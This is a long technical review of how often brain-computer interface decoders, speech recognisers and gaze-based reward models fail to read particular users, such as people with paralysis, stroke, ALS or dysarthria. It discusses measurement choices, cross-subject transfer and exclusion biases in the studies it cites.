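Here N is the number of options and A is the accuracy. With two options, 70% accuracy conveys 0.12 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit for a perfectly reliable yes or no. With 36 options, 70% accuracy conveys 2.75 bits, about 23 times as much. Yet Lee and colleagues required 70% accuracy from the two-option interface and 90% from the 36-option one. If they had used 70% for all three interfaces, 30 people would have failed imagined movement on the first day, two would have failed flicker, and one would have failed rare events. The visual interfaces therefore outperform imagined movement by even more than the published rates suggest.

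Chance matters too. Someone whose true accuracy is exactly 70% will score below 70% about half the time. Acqualagna, Botrel and colleagues (2016), in a large test of a fully automatic BCI, therefore also counted only the people who were significantly below 70%, which in a run of 80 attempts meant below 59%. They analysed 151 beginners who used imagined movement with a decoder that kept adjusting to them. Depending on the definition, their results and those of the other two large studies support very different headlines:

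| People tested on imagined movement | What counts as failure | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|
| 54 people, Lee and colleagues, day 1 | Below 60% | 35% |
| The same 54 | Below 70% | 56% |
| The same 54 | Below 80% | 67% |
| 80 people, Sannelli and colleagues | Below 70% in calibration | Just under 25% |
| The same 80 | Below 70% live | 40% |
| 151 people, Acqualagna and colleagues | Average below 70% live | 40% |
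| The same 151 | Significantly below 70% in the last run | 22.5% |
| The same 151 | Average no better than chance | 11% |

*Motor Imagery and Motor Execution*, a 2025 review, also reports a gap between calibration and live use like the one Sannelli and colleagues found. Accuracy typically drops from about 80% on recordings to about 70% live, and retraining the decoder during use recovers part of the loss. A failure rate calculated from recordings alone will therefore usually be too low.

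The measured failure rate depends on the number of sessions because people's performance varies from day to day. Of the 30 people who failed the imagined movement task on Lee and colleagues' first day, five passed on the second, while three people who had passed on the first day failed on the second. One participant's score rose from 45% to 77%, and another's fell from 88% to 62%. Requiring a pass on both days gives a failure rate of 61%, while accepting a pass on either day gives 46%.

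The choice of decoder made little difference on average but a large one for some individuals. Lee and colleagues trained four decoders on the first day's calibration data and tested them on that day's live data, where they averaged between 67% and 70% accuracy. For one participant, the simplest decoder reached 64% and another reached 90% on the same recording.

Rates can vary widely even under the same protocol. Acqualagna and colleagues ran the same experiment in Berlin and Würzburg, and 31% of participants in Berlin averaged below 70% accuracy, compared with 49% in Würzburg. They could find no good explanation, but suggest that Berlin may have recruited more people with an aptitude for the task. If two groups of more than 70 people can differ this much, a rate from a group of ten is very unreliable.

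### People with disabilities

Healthy volunteers are easy to recruit, but they aren't the people who most need a BCI. Rupp estimated in 2014 that fewer than 5% of BCI studies included people with a real need for one. Those studies suggest that control by imagined movement fails more often after an injury to the brain or spinal cord, though most are too small to estimate how often.

For spinal cord injury, Rupp describes a study of 15 people with complete injuries. Five of the eight with paralysed legs averaged above 70% accuracy, but only one of the seven whose arms were also affected did. Higher injuries may make the signal harder to read, but if the level of injury made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the first group would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The second group is also too small to give a useful estimate of the success rate, since one success in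 seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 58%. A separate comparison also found lower average accuracy in 16 people with spinal cord injuries (66.1%) than in 10 able-bodied people (85.1%).

Besides the injury itself, Rupp lists pain, depression, antispasmodic drugs that alter the EEG, and electrical interference from ventilators as possible reasons for poor performance. Practice doesn't reliably solve the problem. One man with a high spinal injury stayed at about 70% over more than six months and 415 runs, but another paralysed user reached 100% after some months of training and stayed there for almost a decade.

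In *Fast Recognition of BCI-Inefficient Users Using Physiological Features from EEG Signals*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested 24 stroke patients and 10 healthy people on two tasks. When the decoder had to distinguish imagined left-hand movement from imagined right-hand movement, its accuracy exceeded 70% for 5 of the patients and 7 of the healthy people. When it only had to distinguish imagined movement from rest, it passed that threshold for 12 patients and 7 healthy people. Four patients who fell below the threshold on the left-right task scored above 80% on the easier one.

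Telling left from right depends on a difference between the two halves of the brain, and these patients had damage to one half. The easier test needs only a change from rest. Shu and colleagues found that the difference in activation between the two sides predicted accuracy on the left-right test, while total activation predicted accuracy on the easier one. So a patient can be unreadable for one question but readable for another. The healthy group was about 20 years younger on average and used different recording equipment, so the comparison between groups is rough. Results from 24 patients suggest that failure is common after a stroke, but the true success rate on the left-right test could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%.

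The failure rate is harder to estimate for ALS, the disease for which Zhang and colleagues designed their picture system. Shu and colleagues cite a study in which ALS patients' accuracy in the third session correlated strongly with their accuracy in the sixth (0.87). This helps predict who will do well later, but it doesn't show how many patients fail. *A Co-Adaptive Brain-Computer Interface for End Users with Severe Motor Impairment* tested 22 people with various severe impairments and excluded none. They averaged 6.7% better than chance after a correction for luck, an encouraging sign that the signal exists but far from dependable control.

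The newest measurements also come from small samples. In the pilot study *EEG-based brain–computer interface with immersive virtual reality for phantom limb pain* (2026), Roualdes, Moussaoui and colleagues tested seven people who felt pain in an arm they had lost or that nerve damage had paralysed. To join, each had to imagine hand movements well enough for a decoder to reach 70% on the recordings. All seven passed, one on the second of three permitted attempts.

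This result does not show that BCI inefficiency is rare in such patients. Zero failures in a group of seven is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 35%, and Roualdes and colleagues acknowledge that chance may explain their result. Retries also make a test easier to pass, since someone with a 50% chance of passing each time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The pilot excluded people with damage to the brain or spinal cord, so it provides no evidence about stroke or spinal injury.

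*The ASME-speller*, also from 2026, tested an interface that uses sounds, so users don't need to control their eyes. Seven of the ten users exceeded 70% accuracy with 30 options, where guessing would give about 3%. One user scored zero, probably because they moved too much during the recording. Ten people are again too few to estimate a failure rate.

### Is the problem in the user or the system?

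"Illiteracy" suggests that the user lacks a skill a competent person would have. Sannelli and colleagues reject the word because it makes the user responsible for the failure, and prefer "inefficiency" because the system is what needs to improve. The wording matters because severely paralysed people who can't control a BCI may, Rupp warns, come to believe that their brains don't work properly either.

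Critics object to the concept's name, but they also argue that it is methodologically weak and assumes without good evidence that some users have a physical or functional trait that prevents them from using a BCI well. *The Role of Values in Measurement*, a conference poster, similarly argues that the metric records a joint failure of person and machine as a property of the person. The methodological criticism seems right. The concept has no agreed definition, as *Towards User-Centered Design for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface* (Shuqfa and Lakas, 2024) points out, and the same 151 people can have a failure rate of 11% or 40%.

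The best evidence that being unreadable is not a fixed trait comes from adaptive decoders. An ordinary decoder learns from calibration recordings and then stays largely the same. An adaptive one starts with a general model trained on other people's data and adjusts after every attempt. The user gets live feedback from a cursor right away, and learns from it while the decoder adjusts. After a few runs, the software fits a new decoder to the user's own data and keeps adjusting it.

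All five people in Blankertz and Vidaurre's pilot who had failed before gained control this way, including one who had no resting rhythm at the start and developed one during the session. People who do badly on one test are likely to improve somewhat on a second, but in Lee and colleagues' data only 5 of 30 went from failing to passing without any new method, so five out of five is hard to attribute to luck. In a later study, which Acqualagna and colleagues summarise, ten people from the group that had failed from the start tried an adaptive decoder. Five reached 70% and stayed there, two started at chance and improved, and three remained at chance.

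The method did much less for a large group of beginners. Among Acqualagna and colleagues' 151 participants, the share scoring significantly below 70% fell from 27% to 22.5% during the session. Forty percent averaged below 70%, the same share as in Sannelli and colleagues' study, which used an ordinary decoder. Acqualagna's team had no ordinary-decoder group for direct comparison, and they deliberately removed the expert who had checked the settings in the earlier studies. They also prevented the cursor from moving the wrong way in the first three runs, which may have taught some people that a useless strategy was working. So the adaptive method can help some people who would otherwise fail, but nobody has shown that it lowers the failure rate in the general population.

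More practice and better design also help some users. McFarland and Wolpaw describe BCI use as a learned skill, citing a well-trained team's success in a BCI race. In *EEG-Based BCI System Using Adaptive Features Extraction and Classification Procedures*, seven of ten people reached 70% over six sessions and three never did. Rupp reports that some people who couldn't use an ordinary rare-event speller could use one that flashed Albert Einstein's face over the letters, so it would be odd to call them illiterate.

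A recording made before a person first tries to use a BCI can partly predict how well they will do. The predictor that Sannelli and colleagues used takes a short recording of someone relaxing with their eyes open and measures how far the movement-related rhythm rises above the background activity. It correlated 0.53 with later accuracy in their 80 participants. Acqualagna and colleagues then applied the formula from that group to 148 new people, with a different kind of decoder, and again found a correlation of 0.53, whereas few other BCI predictors have held up in such a test.

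So people do differ before training starts, and the critics are wrong if they mean that individual traits play no part. But a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation in accuracy. The rest must come from factors such as the decoder, the instructions, concentration and luck. The predictor also measures the rhythm that imagined movement needs, so a flat rhythm is a good reason to expect trouble with that interface but not with one that uses flickering stimuli.

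The evidence fits a description of the decoder and user together better than a description of the user alone. Someone can check a statement like "this decoder reads this user's imagined movements with 58% accuracy", and perhaps improve the accuracy. Calling the user "BCI-illiterate" sounds permanent, but most of Lee and colleagues' participants who failed at imagined movement succeeded with another interface within the hour.

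### From deliberate control to approval

People who fail at imagined movement often fail because they can't produce the right pattern on purpose. A spontaneous reaction to a bad picture doesn't require that, so 40% is not a good estimate of the share of people whose approval an AI system can't read. Jonas might be very bad at steering a cursor and still have a clear response when he counts the wrong number of ice cubes.

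The 10% rate for rare events seems a closer match, since the error-related potential is also a response to something the person sees. But Lee and colleagues' speller could use 60 flashes to identify one letter, and its users knew what to attend to. A spontaneous reaction to an AI's answer has neither advantage, and its strength also varies between people. The failure rate could easily be higher than 10%.

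Training is also less useful for passive reading. Someone steering a cursor sees it go the wrong way and can try something else, whereas Jonas may never find out that the system classified his annoyance as approval. If he did learn to produce a stronger reaction, the feedback would become deliberate and lose much of its advantage over pressing a button.

Measuring the rate directly would require a study of approval as large as those on imagined movement, with many more people than the ten in Zhang and colleagues' study or the twelve in Kim and colleagues'.

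## Why does a decoder trained on some people fail on others?

A decoder learns how a judgement looks in the recordings of particular people. If a new person's brain, head or electrodes turn the same judgement into a different pattern, the decoder applies a rule that doesn't fit. How much this matters depends on the signal. In 2026, the best decoders identify flickering targets almost perfectly in people they were not trained on, but are right only about half the time when choosing among four imagined movements. Nobody has run a test of comparable size on decoders of approval.

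### One judgement, different voltages

An electrode picks up the summed activity of a very large number of brain cells, mostly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Where that activity appears on the scalp depends on which way the active patch of cortex faces. The folds differ between people, so the same patch might face the forehead in Mara and the side of the head in Jonas. The skull then weakens and blurs the signal, especially where it is thick. As a simplified formula, the recording x from person i is

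x = A_i s + n

Here s is the activity in the brain, A_i describes how person i's head spreads it over the electrodes, and n is everything else the electrodes pick up. Two people with identical brain activity would still give different recordings, because A_i differs. A cap that sits slightly too far back also changes A_i, and a loose electrode adds to n. Brain activity differs too. A distracted person reacts less to an error, responses tend to slow with age, and many drugs alter the brain's background rhythms.

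Suppose a decoder compares two electrodes, one at the front of the head and one further back. In the people who supplied its training data, dissatisfaction produces 4 microvolts at the front and 1 at the back, while satisfaction produces 1 at both. Front minus back is therefore 3 or 0, and the decoder reports dissatisfaction when the difference exceeds 1.5. Jonas's signal is atypical because his dissatisfaction produces 1 microvolt at the front and 4 at the back. The difference is −3, so the decoder always classifies his dissatisfaction as satisfaction, even though his signal is as strong as theirs. A decoder fitted to him could detect it using only the back electrode. A person with a thicker skull might instead have a weak signal, with 2 microvolts at the front and 1 at the back, a difference below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of that person's dissatisfaction, but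 random fluctuations would then set off more false alarms.

*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of probability distributions. Each person i has their own joint distribution P_i(x, y) of recordings x and labels y, and a decoder fitted to some people's distributions has to work on another person's. The people in the training data also differ from each other, so pooling them can blur patterns that are clear in each individual, and training on people who are very unlike the new user can make the decoder worse for that user.

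Euclidean alignment easily removes part of the difference between people. It rescales each person's recordings so that, on average, all electrodes vary equally and independently of each other. This requires some recordings from the new person, but no labels. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) found that it improved most of the decoders tested on an imagined-movement dataset. But Euclidean alignment only matches the overall statistics of the recordings, so it can't reveal that Jonas's dissatisfaction appears at the back.

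### Testing on a stranger

The standard test of cross-subject transfer is leave-one-subject-out. With nine participants, researchers train a decoder on eight and test it on the ninth, then repeat this until each participant has been the test subject once. The main result they report is usually the average of the nine scores.

Many studies have used an easier test. They cut recordings into short pieces and split them randomly between training and testing, so the same people appear in both sets. This inflates the results because a network can also identify people from their EEG. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which an ordinary neural network identified which of 40 people a recording came from 62.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing. If each person has only one label, such as "healthy" or "depressed", a network can recognise the person and repeat the label it saw in training.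 Li and colleagues report that accuracy above 95% when the same people appear in both sets can fall to around 60% on new people.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *OmniEEG-Bench*. In one dataset, people listened to two stories at once, one in each ear, and the decoder had to determine which ear they were attending to. The same pretrained model scored 80% with mixed data and 38% on unseen people, which is worse than guessing. Each listener kept to one ear throughout, so with mixed data the model could get the right answer just by recognising the listener.

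Approval is less vulnerable to this shortcut because the same person is sometimes satisfied and sometimes not. But if Mara likes 90% of the pictures she sees, a decoder that recognises her and always predicts "satisfied" will be right 90% of the time while missing every picture she dislikes.

Leave-one-subject-out evaluation tests a decoder on a person who was not in the training data, but that person usually uses the same model of cap, sits in the same laboratory and does the same task as the people who were. A customer at home may differ in all three respects.

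### Which signals transfer?

Liu and colleagues compared about 20 decoders under two conditions. In one, the decoder learned the task from other people and had no labelled data from the person tested. In the other, it had only a small amount of that person's labelled data. The table gives the best average score in each condition, leaving out MIRepNet, a model pretrained only on imagined movement. With four movements, MIRepNet scored slightly higher than the decoders shown, at 54% without labelled data from the person tested and 63% with it. The scores in both columns are somewhat inflated because each is the best of about 20.

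| What the decoder has to identify | Guessing | Unseen people | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 12 flickering targets | 8% | 97% | 99% |
| Whether a single flash hit the wanted letter, healthy users | 50% | 78% | 69% |
| The same, users with ALS | 50% | 72% | 71% |
| One of 2 imagined movements | 50% | 64% | 77% |
| One of 4 imagined movements | 25% | 53% | 61% |
| Positive, neutral or negative emotion | 33% | 54% | 56% |

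Decoders for flicker and flashes transfer well between people because the equipment sets the rhythm or timing of everyone's response. With flashes, other people's data worked even better than a little of the user's own, though the calibration sets were only 5–10% of one session. Imagined movement depends much more on the individual, and personal data usually helps more. The benefit varies even between similar datasets. On a second dataset with two imagined movements, calibration raised the score from 78% for unseen people to 80%.

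A reaction to an AI's answer is triggered by an event, like the response to a flash. But its content is closer to the emotions in the last row, which were evoked by film clips, and neither condition produced good results there. Calibration used only one clip per emotion, so more personal data might help. Still, these scores give no reason to expect that a decoder for approval will transfer to new people as easily as one for flicker.

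### Nine people, five results each

Average scores don't show which people get left out. Liu and colleagues also report a score for each of the nine people in the test with four imagined movements. They use Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing. With four equally common options, accuracy is 25% + 75% × kappa.

The table includes four decoders. The traditional one combines electrodes so that signal strength differs as much as possible between movements. EEGNet is a small neural network with about 2,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers. BENDR and CBraMod are foundation models: researchers pretrained them on a very large collection of EEG recordings, then adapted them to the task.

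| Person | Traditional, unseen | EEGNet, unseen | BENDR, unseen | CBraMod, unseen | Traditional, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 61% | 48% | 55% | 78% |
| 2 | 27% | 27% | 44% | 47% | 55% |
| 3 | 53% | 70% | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| 4 | 30% | 35% | 41% | 48% | 47% |
| 5 | 30% | 26% | 59% | 43% | 35% |
| 6 | 24% | 28% | 46% | 45% | 42% |
| 7 | 37% | 32% | 64% | 55% | 77% |
| 8 | 57% | 61% | 52% | 60% | 75% |
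| 9 | 40% | 65% | 50% | 62% | 59% |
| Average | 38% | 45% | 51% | 53% | 61% |

EEGNet averaged 45% across nine people, but it scored 61% or higher on four of them and 35% or lower on the other five. For the worst of them, its performance was close to chance.

Person 7 looks like a clear case of an atypical signal. The traditional decoder scored only 37% when trained on the other eight people, but 77% after fewer than 30 examples of each movement from person 7, so the signal did contain information about the movements.

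Person 5 is harder to explain. Calibrating the traditional decoder barely helped, which would normally suggest a weak signal, yet BENDR reached 59% without any of this person's data. Either BENDR uses a feature of the brain signal that the traditional method ignores, or it picks up something else, such as eye movements that go with the instructions on the screen. We can't tell which from accuracy alone, but one decoder's failure, even after calibration, is not enough to call a person unreadable. Person 6 best fits the weak-signal explanation, since no decoder in the table exceeded 46%.

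The comparison between EEGNet and CBraMod is encouraging because CBraMod's higher average comes entirely from the five people whose signals EEGNet decoded least accurately. Their scores rose from 30% to 48% on average, while the other four all scored slightly lower with CBraMod. If this pattern held more widely, pretraining would help people with atypical signals more than the averages suggest. But the comparison covers only nine people doing one task, and MIRepNet, which was pretrained only on imagined movement, had more unequal results, with scores on unseen people ranging from 38% to 78%.

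### Does pretraining remove the need for personal data?

Researchers hope that enough pretraining will give EEG foundation models a general description of brain activity that works for anybody. They can test this by freezing the model, so its description of the signal stays fixed, and training only a simple final layer for each task. If the description is general, that layer should be enough.

Foundation models usually decode unseen people's signals better when the whole model is adjusted than when it is frozen. Liu and colleagues found a significant improvement for nine of the 12 models they tested. On a task with four imagined movements, CBraMod scored 53% on unseen people when fully adjusted and 41% when frozen, while BENDR scored 51% and 32%. Lu and colleagues found that only five of ten frozen models ranked above EEGConformer, a moderate-sized network trained from scratch, compared with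 seven when the whole model was adjusted.

Researchers disagree about whether small networks can match foundation models. In Liu and colleagues' overall ranking, EEGNet came second only to CBraMod, which has 4 million parameters, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the decoders had only a little of a person's own data, the small task-specific ones took most of the first places. Lu and colleagues got the opposite result, with nine of ten adjusted foundation models ranking above EEGNet. They gave every decoder at most 40 examples per person and category, which probably hurts a network trained from scratch more than a pretrained one.

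Results on medical diagnosis are also mixed. In Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues (2025), *EEG-Bench*, the foundation model LaBraM was clearly best at separating abnormal from normal recordings in unseen patients (84%, against 72% for the better of two simple classifiers). For mild traumatic brain injury, a simple classifier scored 81% and LaBraM 74%. The foundation models did very badly at sleep staging, scoring at most 19%, against about 66% for the simple classifiers. Kastrati and colleagues suspect that two of the models couldn't use electrode positions missing from their pretraining. Yet in Lu and colleagues' tests, LaBraM scored 69% on another sleep dataset even with its weights frozen, so how researchers connect a model to new equipment may matter as much as the model.

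The evidence on model size is no clearer. Lu and colleagues found that larger models ranked higher when frozen, while Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship. The two papers also list different sizes for Neuro-GPT, 0.16 million parameters in one and 78.4 million in the other, presumably because one counts only part of the model. With only ten or twelve models in each comparison, this kind of discrepancy could change the conclusion. Lu and colleagues' more useful finding may be that models pretrained on a greater variety of datasets tended to do better, while the number of people and the hours of recording mattered less. But newer models also did better, and they tend to be larger and use more varied data, so it is hard to say which of these factors is responsible.

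Test settings can matter as much as any of these factors. Both teams tested a frozen CBraMod on unseen people from the same nine-person dataset of four imagined movements, but one got 41% and the other got 33%.

### Error-related potentials

Error-related potentials are the signals closest to disapproval, but the large benchmarks contain very little data on them. Lu and colleagues include one dataset. All ten foundation models scored between 48% and 53% on unseen people, whether the models were frozen or adjusted, and guessing gives 50%. EEGConformer did best, at 54%.

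The frozen models did hardly any better with mixed data (54% at best), where they had already seen other responses from the same people, so unfamiliarity with a person's error responses can't be the main problem. The signal is probably readable, since the decoders that Mihić Zidar and colleagues fitted to individuals beat chance on a similar cursor task. Something in the benchmark's set-up seems to have kept the models from detecting it.

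The dataset also has only six people. After setting some aside for testing and for choosing settings, Lu and colleagues could train on only four or five. In 2017, researchers suggested that transfer of error-related potentials needs at least 15 training subjects. That figure is old and surely depends on the decoder and the task. The flash decoders in Liu and colleagues' tests transferred fairly well after training on fewer than ten people. Still, this dataset and Kim and colleagues' robot experiments, which had 12 people, both fall below the suggested minimum.

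The response depends on the task as well as the person. When a cursor jumps the wrong way, everybody sees the error as it happens, so their reactions start at about the same time. When a picture has the wrong number of ice cubes, people notice at different times. Mara may count the cubes first and notice after one second, while Jonas checks the coins first and notices after three. A decoder that uses a fixed stretch of EEG after the picture appears would catch her reaction and miss his, even if the two reactions were identical. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting back from a button press. Without the button, a decoder has to handle differences in how people inspect a picture as well as differences between their brains.

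### Age, illness and smaller responses

Studies have generally found smaller average error responses in older adults and in people with schizophrenia, ADHD or Parkinson's disease. Findings in autism are less consistent. In ALS, the reduction may mainly affect patients who also have trouble with planning and self-control. Most of this research measured how people respond to their own slips in fast button-pressing tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about reactions to a machine's mistakes. Medication also complicates the comparison, because many people with schizophrenia take dopamine-blocking drugs, which can shrink the response by themselves.

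A smaller average doesn't mean that single responses are unreadable. Suppose an error raises the voltage by an average of d microvolts, and the background activity varies around its mean with a standard deviation of σ. With equally common errors and correct actions and a bell-shaped background, the best threshold gives a reading accuracy of

q = Φ(d / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d and σ are both 3, q is 69%. Halving the response to 1.5 lowers q to 60%. But if the background is also half as large in that person, q goes back up to 69%. A group study that averages 100 responses per person reduces the background to a tenth and will easily detect the difference between 3 and 1.5 microvolts, without revealing which of these cases applies.

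Timing can also make an average misleading. If someone's responses are all full-sized but come at slightly different moments, they partly cancel out in the average. A decoder that searches for the peak could still find each response, but one with a fixed time window would miss many.

Single-response results from patients are more informative. The ALS row in the table of signals comes from eight patients using a P300 speller. For each patient, a decoder trained on the others classified single flashes with 72% accuracy, compared with 78% in a dataset of healthy users. The two groups used different equipment, so the gap may have little to do with the disease. These were responses to flashes, not errors, but they show that a brief brain response can still be readable in people with ALS, even by a decoder trained on other patients.

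### Hair and electrode contact

EEG electrodes have to touch the scalp. Most caps press them down, which works best on short, straight or thin hair. Coarse, tightly curled or dense hair lifts the electrodes away, and braids, locs, weaves and wigs can block them altogether. Poor contact raises electrical resistance and adds noise to the signal.

Some research teams exclude people with such hair before recording, and others discard their data afterwards because it is too noisy. Black participants are especially likely to be excluded by these practices. The decoder is then trained on fewer recordings from these people, and it also receives a worse signal from them in use. Here the problem comes from the cap rather than the brain, so better hardware can help directly.

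Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University designed electrodes that clip under cornrows. The braids part the hair where the electrodes must go, then hold them against the scalp. Dry electrodes with comb-like prongs can also reach between hairs, although very thick hair may still keep them off the scalp. Both designs aim to improve contact, which ought to improve decoding, but a resistance measurement doesn't show by how much.

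Software can compensate for a few bad electrodes. When Lu and colleagues blanked random electrodes to simulate sensor failure, accuracy declined gradually on most tasks, and one model, BIOT, stayed stable with up to 40% of electrodes missing. With 60% or 80% missing, most models did little better than chance. Hair is likely to be a harder test, because a badly seated electrode usually delivers noise instead of nothing, and the bad electrodes cluster where the hair is thickest.

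People can also be excluded after their signals are recorded, when the data is cleaned. Liu and colleagues list removing participants with very low task performance or excessive noise as a common way to clean pretraining data. They recommend careful cleaning and cite earlier work in which a smaller dataset without low-quality participants produced better models. But "low performance" means that some existing decoder couldn't read the person's signals, so removing the person makes sense only if the recording is nothing but noise. Person 7, for example, would have counted as a poor participant if judged by EEGNet's results. Removing such people from the training data leaves the next model with even fewer examples of atypical signals, and removing them from the test data as well would hide the model's failures on them.

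### Universal and calibration-free decoding

The word "universal" is common in this field. The title of the NeuroLM paper describes the model as universal, and Lu and colleagues describe BIOT, LaBraM and BrainOmni as attempts at universal EEG representations. Liu and colleagues conclude that current models haven't achieved universality.

The narrower claim that a decoder is "calibration-free" is fair for some interfaces. A flicker interface that is 97% accurate on people it wasn't trained on hardly needs a calibration session. The choice of decoder still matters a great deal, since the foundation model LUNA scored 9% on the same task, about the same as guessing. The claim is much weaker for imagined movement, and Zhang and colleagues concede that it does not yet hold for satisfaction with a picture.

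The term can also cover methods that place different demands on the user. Some need nothing from a new person. Others, such as Euclidean alignment, need recordings but no labels. This is a much smaller burden than a calibration session, but the first few minutes may still be unreliable. Adaptive decoders drop the separate session and learn during use. This can work with imagined movement because the software sets the direction in which the user should move the cursor and can check its readings against it.

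A system that reads approval has no such answer key. If it classifies Jonas's annoyance as satisfaction and then trains on that label, it will become more likely to repeat the mistake. To correct the decoder, someone has to find out what Jonas thought, and the simplest way is to ask him.

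## Whom do speech, gaze, facial and click feedback leave out?

Asking Jonas helps only if the system can read his answer. Speech, gaze, facial expressions and clicks need no electrodes, but each depends on muscles, eyes or skills that some people lack or use differently. This problem is best documented for speech. In September 2025, the most accurate of eight commercial speech recognisers got about half the words wrong for people with severe speech impairments.

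### Speech

When a user tells a voice assistant "no, the other one", a recogniser usually turns the recording into text, and the assistant treats the text as if the user had typed it. Researchers score recognisers by their word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words the person said, S is how many of them the recogniser replaced with other words, D is how many it left out, and I is how many it added. The formula counts all words equally, although the meaning of feedback often depends on one word. If "do not send it" becomes "do send it", the word error rate is only 25%, but the assistant does the opposite of what the user asked. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. For "how do you spell exercise", one system produced "how do you feel exercise" and another "how to spell exercise".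 Only the second keeps the meaning, yet its error rate is 40%, compared with 20% for the first.

Speech recognisers now transcribe most typical speech accurately. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best system on a public leaderboard gets about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud and 5–12% when they speak spontaneously. But averages can hide large differences between speakers. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (2026), one recogniser had an average error rate of 9.88% across 13 speakers. The rate was between 6% and 8.5% for nine of them, but 32% for one.

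Dysarthria is slurred, slow or imprecise speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles, as in cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or ALS. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS. The best system for each level of severity got 0.9% of words wrong in mild cases, 17.7% in moderate cases and 51.8% in severe ones. Among the four people in the severe group, the error rate averaged over all the systems was 49% for one person and 78% for another.

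Four of the systems were language models that take audio directly. On severe dysarthria they did no better than ordinary speech recognisers, though an ability to guess unclear words from context might have helped them. GPT-4o sometimes drifted into the wrong language. Instructing it to transcribe the English word for word cut its error rate in severe cases from 60% to 53%.

Alsayegh and Masood left out recordings of fewer than three words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop", which may be the most useful words for feedback. A system that only has to distinguish "yes" from "no" could do much better than these figures because it can ignore every other word, but it also has no context to help it.

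Some people with Parkinson's disease have a breathy or almost whispered voice. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on whispered speech. Several systems, including Google's Gemini, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when people whispered, but four did worse because they left whispered words out. In one set-up built on OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, a filter meant to detect speech discarded much of the audio, and the error rate rose from 1.0% to 42.9%. A better recogniser would not have helped, because the missing words never reached it.

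With stuttered speech, the error rate also depends on what counts as correct. A person may say "I I want to go" and mean "I want to go". *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 freely available recognisers against both versions. The lowest error rate was 13.85% for the intended words and 17.20% for the words as spoken, each from a different recogniser. The recogniser that best preserved the repetitions came fifth at recovering the intended sentence. Feedback usually calls for the intended sentence, but even the recogniser that was best at recovering it transcribed one speaker's "I had therapy", spoken with several repetitions, as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

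Recognisers also do consistently worse with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, as *EvolveCaptions* (2025) reports, mainly because developers train them on fluent speech with typical rhythm and articulation. Dialect can have a similar effect for people without any impairment. In 2020, Stanford researchers tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which on average got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Recognisers have improved a great deal since, so those figures are out of date, but general improvement does not automatically close a gap like this.

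### Is the speech gap closing?

Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates fell about threefold for dysarthric speech and fivefold for typical speech. Whether the gap narrowed depends on how one measures it. If the rates had started at 30% and 10%, for example, they would have ended at 10% and 2%. The difference would have shrunk from 20 percentage points to 8, but the ratio of dysarthric to typical error rates would have grown from 3 to 5.

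Collecting more atypical speech helps. The Speech Accessibility Project recorded more than 400 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a past stroke. Zheng and colleagues describe a challenge in which 22 teams competed to recognise this kind of speech from speakers who were not in the training data. The winning team adapted an existing recogniser and reached an error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for an older version of Whisper without adaptation. A newer version of Whisper did worse, at 22.81%, so progress on ordinary speech had not carried over to these speakers.

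The winning system still worked much better for some people than others. For speakers with ALS, the average error rate was 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For those with Parkinson's disease, it was nearly 10%, with a standard deviation of 14, so a few people must have had very high error rates. People with Parkinson's had supplied about three-quarters of the recordings, which suggests that having a lot of data from a group isn't enough if its members vary a lot. The low overall error rate is consistent with the 52% for severe dysarthria, since many of the project's speakers were probably easier to understand.

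Most of this progress is in English. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in LowResource Languages* (2025) reports a 21.7% relative reduction in errors for Akan, a language spoken in Ghana, after training on impaired speech collected by a community project. A reduction of that size would lower a 50% error rate to 39%. Earlier work in English achieved relative reductions of 31% and 39%, but it started with a better recogniser and had almost a million training samples.

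### Whose eyes does a gaze reward use?

Gaze could show which parts of an answer a person read carefully, skipped or reread. The best-known attempt to use it in a reward model is GazeReward, introduced in *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024). When GazeReward scores an answer, a separate model predicts how a reader's eyes would move over the text, such as how long they would rest on each word, so no one's actual gaze is recorded. A small network converts these predictions into the format the reward model uses for text, and the reward model scores the answer from the text and the predictions together.

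Adding the predicted gaze improved the reward models. The accuracy of one built on Llama 3 rose from 65.5% to 71.5% on one dataset of human preferences and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe gains of over 10%, but these are relative to the starting accuracy, and the largest is about 9 percentage points. They also report a gain of more than 40% on a separate benchmark, where a model went from 41.2% to 60.5%. That figure makes the improvement sound more impressive than it was, because the model started out worse than guessing.

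Predicted gaze features can't personalise the reward, however useful they are. If t is the text and g(t) is the predicted gaze, the reward is r(t, g(t)), which depends only on t. Mara and Jonas would get the same score for the same answer, even if one of them read every word and the other gave up after a line.

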